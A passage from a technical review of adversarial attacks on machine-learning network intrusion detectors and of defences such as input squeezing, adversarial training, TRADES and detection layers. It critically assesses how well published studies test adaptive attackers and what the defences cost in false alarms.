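| Photographs | Three-bit rounding | 100% | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| | Median filter, 2 × 2 | 100% | 0.214 | 0.205 |
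| | Combined detector | 100% | 0.214 | 0.601 |

Coarse rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes. A distance of 3.86 is equivalent to turning about 15 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, and 1.38 to turning about two. Median smoothing gave no protection by this measure. On photographs, the detector gave the adversarial images a lower mean suspicion score (0.168) than unaltered images (0.225).

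On photographs, attackers needed a smaller change to fool the combined detector than to fool three-bit rounding alone. These distances are only upper limits on what an attacker needs, because a better search might find closer samples. Differences between the searches may explain this unexpected result.

Sharma and Chen evaded the combined detector without designing an attack specifically for it. The Carlini and Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, that controls by how much the wrong class must outscore the others. Xu and colleagues had tested with κ at 10. Sharma and Chen raised κ for this attack and for EAD, a variant that also limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The table shows how often their untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, evaded the detector.

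| Images | κ | Carlini and Wagner | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 0% | 24% |
| | 20 | 15% | 80% |
| | 40 | 87% | 97% |
| Photographs | 10 | 32% | 46% |
| | 30 | 78% | 78% |
| | 70 | 100% | 100% |

A higher κ pushes the sample further past the decision boundary, so squeezing no longer changes the prediction and the suspicion score stays low. An iterative version of FGSM also succeeded every time with a large enough perturbation budget. This required visible distortion on digits but not on photographs.

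Adding more defences also gave only limited extra protection. He et al. combined three independent detectors of adversarial images and raised an alarm if any one of them flagged an image. The distance needed for a successful attack on photographs rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Samples crafted to beat one detector also fooled each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time, so the detectors shared many weaknesses. APELID+ and IDS-Anta++ also combine several defences, so a test of either should attack the whole system at once.

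### What carries over to flow records

APELID+ and RobEns both use five-bit rounding. On digit images, that setting increased the distance an adaptive attacker needed by only about 4%. The high-confidence method should also work on tabular data, because a flow record altered well beyond the decision boundary will often keep its benign label after rounding.

The distances and success rates measured on images do not apply to flow records. An image attacker can change every pixel independently, whereas a flow attacker may control only a few columns. If only three columns, each scaled from 0 to 1, can change, the largest possible L2 distance is √3 (about 1.73), so the attacker could not make a change of 3.86, the mean needed against one-bit rounding on digits. A defence that only raises the required distance on images could therefore block some attacks on flow records completely.

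The opposite can also happen, because no person views flow records and an attacker can change them more than they could change an image. The image experiments also used only neural networks, so they provide no evidence about tree ensembles.

### Gradient masking

Rounding can make a detector look much more robust than it is, because FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, which is zero between rounding thresholds. Running them directly on a detector with five-bit rounding might produce no successful attacks, even though raising a feature from 0.42 to 0.44 would change its rounded value and perhaps the label.

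He and colleagues avoided this gradient masking by computing gradients on the network without the rounding step and checking each candidate with rounding switched on. They also tried a method that assigns a probability to each rounding level and adjusts those probabilities using gradients. It succeeded on every digit at every precision from one to seven bits, but needed larger changes than the first method.

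Random noise and one-step adversarial training can mask gradients too. Certain patterns in the results suggest that an attack has missed evasions:

- **A single step does more damage than many.** PGD can reach any point that FGSM reaches with the same budget, so a properly tuned PGD attack should do at least as well. LARAR scored lower under FGSM than under PGD, although PGD's small steps may be the cause there.
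- **Transferred samples beat white-box samples.** An attacker who knows the model could have used the transferred samples too. Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern after one-step training.
- **A search without gradients succeeds where gradients fail.** TabNet kept all its accuracy on botnet records under gradient steps and lost all of it to genetic search.
- **Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows.** If an attacker can change every column without limit, copying a benign record must eventually work. This sign is less useful when some columns cannot change.

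These patterns show that an attack was weak but don't identify the cause, since too few steps or a badly chosen step size can produce them without any masking.

### Why adversarial training has held up better

On images, adversarial training with an iterative attack such as PGD has withstood adaptive tests better than rounding or smoothing. One reason is that PGD attacks the latest version of the network throughout training, so the network learns against an adaptive attacker. Adding rounding to a finished classifier involves no such training.

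Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, whereas rounding changes only the inputs. In the earlier linear example, adversarial training favoured the weights that raised the margin under attack from −0.2 to 0.15. With rounding, the weights stay the same, so an attacker can often overcome the defence with a slightly larger change. An adversarially trained network also has no separate cleaning step to imitate or bypass, so running PGD on the finished network already accounts for the whole defence.

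One-step training and adversarial retraining lack much of this advantage, and even iterative training protects mainly against the kinds and sizes of input change used in training.

The gains on flow records are more modest. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of the network tested by Nasir and colleagues from 8.9% to 28.7% under PGD attacks (ε = 0.3) on the trained network itself. This is a real improvement, but the network was still wrong most of the time.

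### AMDS, a test with white-box adaptive attacks

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, attacked an intrusion detector with full knowledge of its defence. Their system runs six classifiers, four of them tree-based, and measures three warning signals: the uncertainty of the combined prediction, the disagreement among the classifiers, and the record's distance from typical benign traffic. A weighted sum of the signals gives a suspicion score. The system then guesses the general type of attack and reweights the signals and classifiers to suit it.

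The two adaptive attacks were designed to both cause a misclassification and lower the suspicion score. One started from benign samples and searched in random directions, while the other started from FGSM samples and approximated the gradient. The table gives accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and the share of samples that AMDS flagged as adversarial.

| Attack | Undefended ensemble | AMDS | Flagged by AMDS |
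|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD, L∞ | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 83.4% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, approximate gradient | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

Under the stronger adaptive attack, which succeeded 4.2% of the time, AMDS kept 94.4% accuracy and the undefended ensemble kept 95.8%. Olukola and Rahimi emphasise the AMDS figure, but the comparison shows no benefit from the defence. The attack barely harmed the undefended ensemble, so this test could not show that the defence works.

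Other results also suggest that the attacks were weak. Neither adaptive attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attacker's goals may conflict, but a poor search would produce the same result. Ordinary PGD with an L2 limit did far more damage than either adaptive attack, although it did not take the suspicion score into account.

The two PGD results are also hard to reconcile. The ensemble kept 95.5% accuracy under the L∞ attack but only 83.4% under the L2 attack, although both attacks had a budget of 0.02. Any change with an L2 norm of at most 0.02 also changes each feature by at most 0.02, so the L∞ attack could have used every change available to the L2 attack and should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Unless the test records differed, the L∞ attack missed many evasions.

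AMDS did help against two simple changes that use no gradients. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8% when random noise was added to each feature, and from 49.1% to 55.2% when every feature was shifted by 0.05 standard deviations. Both kinds of sample had been used to learn the weights, and neither was designed to evade AMDS. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS scored 52.7% across all the non-adaptive attacks, compared with 52.9% for the undefended ensemble.

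The study also compared AMDS with adversarial training, which scored 80.3% across all the non-adaptive attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, slightly below the undefended ensemble's 80.9%. This is weak evidence against adversarial training. The undefended ensemble still averaged 92.5% under the gradient attacks, so adversarial training had little damage to prevent there. The noise and the shift caused most of the harm, and the shift was more than twice the training budget of 0.02.

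### A defence that disturbs the attacker's probing

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a defence against the silent probing described above. Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP) monitors the detector's workload for abrupt changes that could indicate probing. It then adds random noise to the features before classification, with more noise on those that have moved furthest from their normal values. For example, a packet size of 600 bytes might become 603. The noise is meant to mislead an attacker trying to work out how the detector classifies traffic.

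The tests used a random forest and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Attack | Accuracy before AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Detection rate before AFP | Detection rate with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transferred samples | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Boundary search | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

AFP raised accuracy in all three tests but made the detector miss more attacks. Under silent probing, the detector with AFP was 89.06% accurate. Labelling every flow benign would have given the same accuracy, because 89.06% of the flows in the full test set were benign. The boundary test contained only 100 flows.

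Ennaji and colleagues also report 99.3% accuracy when AFP runs only on suspicious traffic. In that test, AFP altered 100 of 1,314,720 flows, and accuracy matched that of the undefended detector on ordinary traffic. The result shows that AFP does little harm when it rarely runs, but not how well it protects the detector.

No test involved an attacker who knew about AFP. Its noise is centred on zero, so averaging over repeated probes could remove much of it. An informed attacker might also trigger the noise deliberately, since the detection rates suggest that the noise makes attacks harder to detect.

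### Which studies attacked the defended detector

Bunzel and Siwakoti built two detectors to catch PANDA's samples, and both examine only the timing bits that PANDA alters. One measures how much of an autoencoder's reconstruction error falls on those bits. It flagged 99.7% of altered traffic windows, with two false alarms among 39,058 clean windows, but it caught only 28% and 24% for two kinds of attack on a smart bulb. The other flagged 98.6% of altered windows after the researchers had saved them as packets, but by then the samples had lost most of their ability to evade the original detector.

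Bunzel and Siwakoti state that this experiment assumes a defender who knows the attack and an attacker who does not know the defence. They leave adaptive attacks to future work, but add that an attacker who altered other fields and kept the timing close to normal might evade both detectors.

The table compares how researchers tested the main defences for intrusion detectors. An attack on the defended detector counts as adaptive here even if it uses an ordinary method such as PGD.

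| Defence | Samples crafted against the defended detector? | Budget | Constraints on the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV_NN (Heydari and colleagues) | Yes | ε = 0.15 stated, 0.10 reached by PGD | None reported |
| LARAR (Nasir and colleagues) | Yes | ε = 0.3 | None reported |
| Adversarial training on botnet data (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Yes | L2 distance of 12 | FENCE keeps related columns consistent |
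| APELID+ (Nguyen and colleagues) | No | Not stated | None reported |
| Squeezing in RobEns (Alkadi and colleagues) | Not shown | ε = 0.1 for FGSM | None reported |
| Squeezing of tree inputs (Sirait and Triwinarko) | No | ε = 0.1 for the genetic attack | None reported |
| IDS-Anta++ (Zaman and Shahzad) | No | ε = 0.1 for FGSM | None reported |
| Diffusion purification (Merzouk and colleagues) | No | ε = 0.03 in the main FGSM test | None reported |
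| Dropping changeable columns (elShehaby and Matrawy) | No, padding ignores the detector | Random padding | Real packets |
| Timing detectors (Bunzel and Siwakoti) | No | ε = 0.5 on each timing bit | Only timing bits change |
| Isolation forest against silent probing (Ennaji and colleagues) | No | 0.15 standard deviations, possibly per step | Related columns not recalculated |
| AFP (Ennaji and colleagues) | No | Not stated | None reported |
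| AMDS (Olukola and Rahimi) | Yes, two attacks | Not stated for these attacks | None reported |

No study in the table tests feature squeezing, diffusion purification, noise injection on flow records, IDS-Anta++ or the timing detectors against an attacker who targets the complete system. Their published scores apply to static attackers. The isolation forest caught only 16% of the traffic altered by Ennaji and colleagues, who had kept their changes small to avoid anomaly detectors in general but had not targeted this one.

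Adversarial training has been tested more strictly, but only the botnet experiment also enforced constraints, and its attack relied on gradients. AMDS is the only system with a separate detection layer that was tested against a white-box adaptive attack, and that attack was too weak to be conclusive. Researchers disagree about how realistic such attackers are, but the evidence is incomplete either way. An operator who expects only static attackers can use the existing scores, but nobody knows how far most of those scores would fall if attackers knew the defence.

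*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), from a neighbouring field, offers a useful model for better tests. It studies how household devices can disguise their traffic from an observer who uses a classifier to identify them. For each defence, the researchers train an attacker from scratch on both clean traffic and traffic protected by that defence, then test it on further traffic protected in the same way. Comparing this attacker with one trained only on clean traffic shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the defence.

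The equivalent test for an intrusion detector would search for feasible evasions of the cleaning step and the classifier together, then repeat the search on the undefended classifier. Researchers could do this with existing tools. MOEVA, the genetic search in CAA, needs only output probabilities, so it could run on a forest with rounded inputs, where gradients are zero.

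## The cost in accuracy on clean traffic

Most of the traffic a detector processes is harmless, so a defence that slightly lowers the detector's accuracy on unaltered flows can do more harm than good. Published results are mixed. Debicha and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly lowered clean accuracy, while Nguyen and colleagues reported a slight gain for APELID+. Theory predicts a loss only under some conditions.

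### Useful features that an attacker can alter

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Their data have the same form as in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time.

Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of +0.3 or −0.3 depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the weak features. As in the earlier proof, an attacker can reverse all the weak features, here by changing each one by 0.6. The sign of the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this attack,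 but its clean accuracy is only 95%.

No classifier can avoid this choice, as a simple count shows. In 10,000 clean records, the strong feature is wrong in 500, and in nearly all of those the weak features indicate the other class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 400 of these 500 conflicts, or 80%. The attack then reverses the weak features in the other 9,500 records, making them look exactly like the conflicts. The classifier therefore misclassifies at least 80% of them by following the weak features. At most 1,900 of the 10,000 records are still classified correctly.

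The general limit is

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the share of records in which the strong feature is right and δ is the clean error rate. With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% allows at most 76%. More training data cannot raise this limit, and it applies to trees as well as neural networks.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Classifiers that used only the features most strongly related to the label were robust without adversarial training. Adding weaker features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Dropping the columns that an attacker can change may likewise make an intrusion detector more robust but less accurate on clean traffic.

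The proof applies only if the attacker can alter every weak feature, so the limit may not hold if some of those features describe the server's replies.

### A boundary closer to benign traffic

Robustness can also reduce accuracy when the detector uses only one feature. In the earlier tree example, benign flows carry at most 1,600 bytes per second and malicious flows at least 2,000, so a threshold of 1,650 still catches a malicious flow that an attacker has slowed by 300. If the attacker can slow it by 500, the threshold has to drop below 1,500, and the detector then flags the benign flows between 1,500 and 1,600.

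Adversarial training usually alters benign records as well as malicious ones, which in this example reduces accuracy on clean traffic unnecessarily. With changes of 300 in both directions, benign flows reach 1,900 and malicious flows drop to 1,700, so no threshold separates them. Attackers have no reason to make benign traffic look malicious, so training could alter only the malicious records, which would leave the threshold of 1,650 available.

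Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of unaltered records that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to flip the classification. The robust error is the sum of the two, so a detector with a natural error of 2% and a boundary error of 15% has a robust error of 17%.

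"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an extreme example, a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows every strip has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always reach the neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives every point the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The corresponding intrusion detector would flag every flow, so no attack could evade it, but it would be useless because it would also flag all benign traffic.

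### TRADES and its weight

Zhang and colleagues turned this split into a training method called TRADES, whose loss function has one term for accuracy and one for robustness:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

The score f(x) is positive if the classifier classifies the record as malicious and negative otherwise, and the label y is +1 for malicious records and −1 for benign ones. The function φ is small for large positive inputs and large for negative ones. The accuracy term is therefore small when the score has the correct sign.

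The robustness term compares the score of the original record with the score of its worst altered version, without using the label. It depends on the product of the two scores, so it is small when they have the same sign and large when the alteration flips the sign.

The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy on clean traffic and robustness. Suppose a malicious record has a score of 2, and φ is the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ) for an input a. The table shows the robustness term for two possible scores of the altered record.

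| Score of the altered record | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (same label) | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| −1 (flipped label) | 3.07 | 1.15 |
| Extra loss from the flip | 3.00 | 0.35 |

Training concentrates on clean accuracy when λ = 10, because a flipped label adds little to the loss, and gives much more weight to stable scores when λ = 1. In the example with strips, the solution approaches the perfectly accurate classifier as λ grows and the single-label classifier as λ shrinks towards zero.

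*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the same loss but multiplies the robustness term by β, so a larger β means more robustness. Anyone copying a setting from a paper needs to check which convention the paper uses.

On images, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57% under white-box attacks, compared with at most 47% for a group of earlier defences. Heydari et al. and Nasir et al. both give equal weight to the losses on clean and altered flow records, so they test only one point on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. An operator could train several detectors with different weights and choose the most robust one with an acceptable false positive rate.

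### When robustness need not cost anything

A model can be made robust without losing accuracy on clean traffic if the gap between the classes is wider than the changes an attacker can make. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two boundaries that both classify every training point correctly, where the one from adversarial training lies further from the points. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved also disappears if the strong feature always indicates the correct class.

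Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on sets of different sizes and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on the smallest ones, especially for handwritten digits, because the altered samples acted as extra training data. The benefit shrank as the sets grew, and with enough data adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. It might therefore improve a detector's accuracy on rare attacks, which have few training examples, while reducing it on the much more plentiful benign traffic.

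Extra data may also reduce the loss of accuracy on clean traffic. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels additional records and the robust model trains on these and the original data. Networks produce plenty of unlabelled flows, but if the ordinary model labels a new kind of attack as benign, the robust model will learn the same mistake.

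### How accuracy hides false alarms

Attacks usually make up a tiny share of real traffic, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to the alerts analysts receive. If 1,000 of a million flows are malicious, a defence that raises both error rates by the same small amount adds 999 false alerts for every extra missed attack.

| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 98% |
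| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Malicious flows caught | 990 | 980 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.50% |
| Share of alerts that are real | 50% | 16% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, but false alarms increase fivefold. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need 333 hours to review the extra false alarms. A detector that labelled every flow benign would be 99.90% accurate on this traffic.

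The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If π is the share of flows that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a test set where half the flows are malicious, the same change in error rates lowers precision only from 99.9% to 99.5%. Staged datasets often contain a large share of attacks, so a detector can have excellent precision on them even if it would overwhelm its operators with false alarms on a real network.

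### TabularBench on botnet traffic

The most direct evidence on tabular data comes from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*. They trained more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). One of the five, a version of the CTU-13 botnet dataset, has 756 features, and only 0.74% of its records are botnet traffic.

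The benchmark's main results give clean and robust "accuracy", but according to the appendix, the attacks target only the malicious class, and the clean figures match the detection rates there. The main results therefore do not measure false alarms. The last two columns below estimate false alarms from the appendix's precision scores and a test set of about 55,000 records, about 400 of them botnet traffic.

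| Network | Detected, ordinary training | Detected, adversarial training | Detected under CAA, ordinary | Detected under CAA, adversarial | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 7 | 7 |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 7 | 3 |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.3% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 88 | 42 |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% | 1 | 1 |
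| TabNet | 96.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 17 | 1 |

Adversarial training made VIME far more robust with no visible loss of accuracy on clean traffic. After the same training, RLN missed about two more botnet records, a difference that could easily be chance, but raised about half as many false alarms, so most operators would probably prefer the adversarially trained version.

The small losses in accuracy suggest that a wide gap separates most botnet records from benign ones in this dataset. VIME's 94.0% may also overstate how well the defence works, because it comes from the shorter genetic search, and the longer one completely defeated the undefended VIME network.

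After adversarial training, TabNet detected only about one botnet record in 400, but its accuracy over all records was still 99.3%, which almost completely hides the loss. Its AUC fell only from 0.996 to 0.978, so it still gave most botnet records higher scores than benign ones. A lower alarm threshold might restore much of its detection rate on clean traffic, but its robustness at that threshold would need a new test.

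### Higher detection with more false alarms

The same benchmark shows a clearer loss of accuracy on phishing addresses, where half the records are malicious. The false positive rates here are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Network | Detected, ordinary | Detected, adversarial | Detected under CAA, ordinary | Detected under CAA, adversarial | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, adversarial |
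|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.9% | 8.9% | 56.7% | 6% | 8% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 95.2% | 10.8% | 56.2% | 6% | 9% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 93.4% | 49.5% | 69.8% | 7% | 8% |
| STG | 93.3% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 22% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 91.8% | 5% | 59% |

After adversarial training, all five networks detect more phishing addresses in clean traffic, but they also flag more harmless ones. The two most robust networks have by far the highest false positive rates, and TabNet flags more than half of all harmless addresses.

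Simonetto and colleagues also trained botnet detectors on synthetic records from several generators. A VIME network trained on records from a generator called CTGAN had a detection rate of 100% under attack, but it flagged essentially every flow. An STG network that combined adversarial training with records from another generator, TVAE, kept a detection rate of 98.3% under attack but wrongly flagged more than half of the benign flows. Like the single-label classifier in the example with strips, these networks resist evasion because they hardly distinguish between the classes.

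Synthetic data did not always have this effect. Cutmix creates a record by combining half the features of one row with half of those of another row from the same class. An RLN network trained with Cutmix and adversarial samples detected 95.3% of botnet records both with and without an attack, and its precision rounds to 100%. Its detection rate was about two percentage points lower than with adversarial training alone, but it eliminated almost all the false alarms.

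These results also make it harder to interpret the benchmark's finding that clean and robust performance are correlated after adversarial training. On a credit-scoring dataset, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. If both measures cover only the class under attack, a network that flags more records scores higher on both, so part of the correlation may reflect how many records each network flags.

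*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes to the input fooled the more accurate models. The classifiers had different architectures, so the comparison does not show how making one model more robust affects its accuracy.

### Reported gains in clean accuracy

Heydari and colleagues trained ADV_NN with a gradually increasing perturbation budget. It was about 7.5 points more accurate on clean traffic than the plain network, which seems to contradict the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Precision fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, while the detection rate rose from 81% to 98%.

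Those scores imply that about 64% of the test records were malicious and that the false positive rate rose from about 25% to 35%. ADV_NN gained accuracy by catching more attacks in a test set that was mostly attacks. On the network with a million flows, it would raise about 350,000 false alarms instead of 250,000, and accuracy would fall from about 75% to 65%. The random forest's false positive rate was about 7%.

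Heydari and colleagues varied the weights of their two extra loss terms but did not compare the rising budget with a fixed one, so their results cannot show whether raising the budget gradually reduces the loss of accuracy on clean traffic. Nasir and colleagues (2026) started from a much better plain network, and adversarial training raised clean accuracy on the same dataset by only 0.7 points.

Class balancing may also explain reported gains. Tafreshian and Zhang (2025), in *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, combined adversarial training with SMOTE, which creates synthetic records for the smaller class. Clean accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points in all four of their comparisons. They state that SMOTE improved detection on unaltered data, while adversarial training had little effect on that data and slightly increased false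 positives.

Their tables only show results for the two methods combined, so readers can't check how much each contributed. For the deep-learning ensemble on UNSW-NB15, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 88.5% while precision fell from 96.6% to 93.9%. That means false alarms rose from 2.5 to about 5 for every 100 malicious flows in the test set. The ensemble of traditional classifiers improved on both measures, with false alarms falling from about 40 to 22 per 100 malicious flows.

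Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues (2026), in *From Hardening to Understanding*, compared adversarial samples with counterfactuals. To make a counterfactual, their program searches for the smallest change to a record that flips the original detector's prediction, and discards any result that breaks the domain constraints. They then add the altered record to the training set with its original label. In effect, this is adversarial retraining with an attack that minimises the change and satisfies the constraints.

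The study used NSL-KDD and a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, and reports F1 scores for each type of traffic. On NSL-KDD, counterfactuals helped most with two rare types of attack. F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.31 for attempts to gain access from outside, and from 0.12 to 0.17 for attempts to gain administrator rights. On CIC-IDS2017, the best method depended on the attack. For example, training on FGSM samples did best on FTP password guessing, while counterfactuals did best on port scans and Slowloris.

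Extra data and a changed class balance could explain much of this. The adversarial samples doubled every class, so they added data without changing the balance. The counterfactuals added relatively more records to the rare classes, which gained most. Training also used only a fifth of the available NSL-KDD records, and Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce.

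A useful control would add the same number of SMOTE records to each class and train the same network. Al-Essa and colleagues used one data split and one random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. They report scores only for unaltered records, so it is unclear whether either method made the detector more robust.

The original detector, with neither method applied, had the highest F1 score (0.47) on one type of attack, Slowhttptest, which ties up a web server with very slow requests. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which adversarial training left accuracy and robustness uneven across classes. In one of them, adjusting the weight of each class during training lowered overall performance. An operator needs detection rates for each type of attack, because a small average loss could come entirely from one of them.

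### The cost of squeezing and reconstruction

TabularBench tests only adversarial training and synthetic data, on the grounds that other defences fail against attackers who know about them. Comparing how much accuracy the other defences lose on clean traffic therefore relies on separate experiments with different data and detectors.

| Defence | Measure | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
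| Five-bit rounding of photographs (Xu and colleagues) | Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Five-bit rounding plus adversarial samples, random forest (Alkadi and colleagues) | Accuracy | 99% | 90% |
| Dropping changeable columns, UNSW-NB15 (elShehaby and Matrawy) | F1 | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Diffusion purification with 44 steps, UNSW-NB15 (Merzouk and colleagues) | Accuracy | 86% | 80% |

Rounding alone reduced accuracy only slightly on photographs, and Sirait and Triwinarko's tree ensembles lost at most 4% of their accuracy on flow records. A loss of that size could still matter a great deal if it consisted of false alarms. The forest lost nine points with both rounding and adversarial samples, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the loss.

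Purification reduced accuracy on clean traffic by six percentage points, the largest measured loss of any input-cleaning method tested alone here. If the loss were the same on benign flows, a million of them would produce about 60,000 extra false alarms. Purifying only the flows that the detector is unsure about would limit the loss, but an attacker could avoid purification by crafting samples that the detector confidently labels benign.

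None of the scores in the table separates missed attacks from false alarms. A fairer comparison would set every detector's threshold to the same false positive rate on clean traffic, as Zaro did at about 1%, and then measure detection with and without an adversarial attack. If a defence also flags suspicious inputs, every benign flow it flags should count as a false alarm. On a network where one flow in a thousand is malicious, the shared false positive rate would have to be well below 1%, because a 1% rate produces about ten false alarms for every malicious flow.
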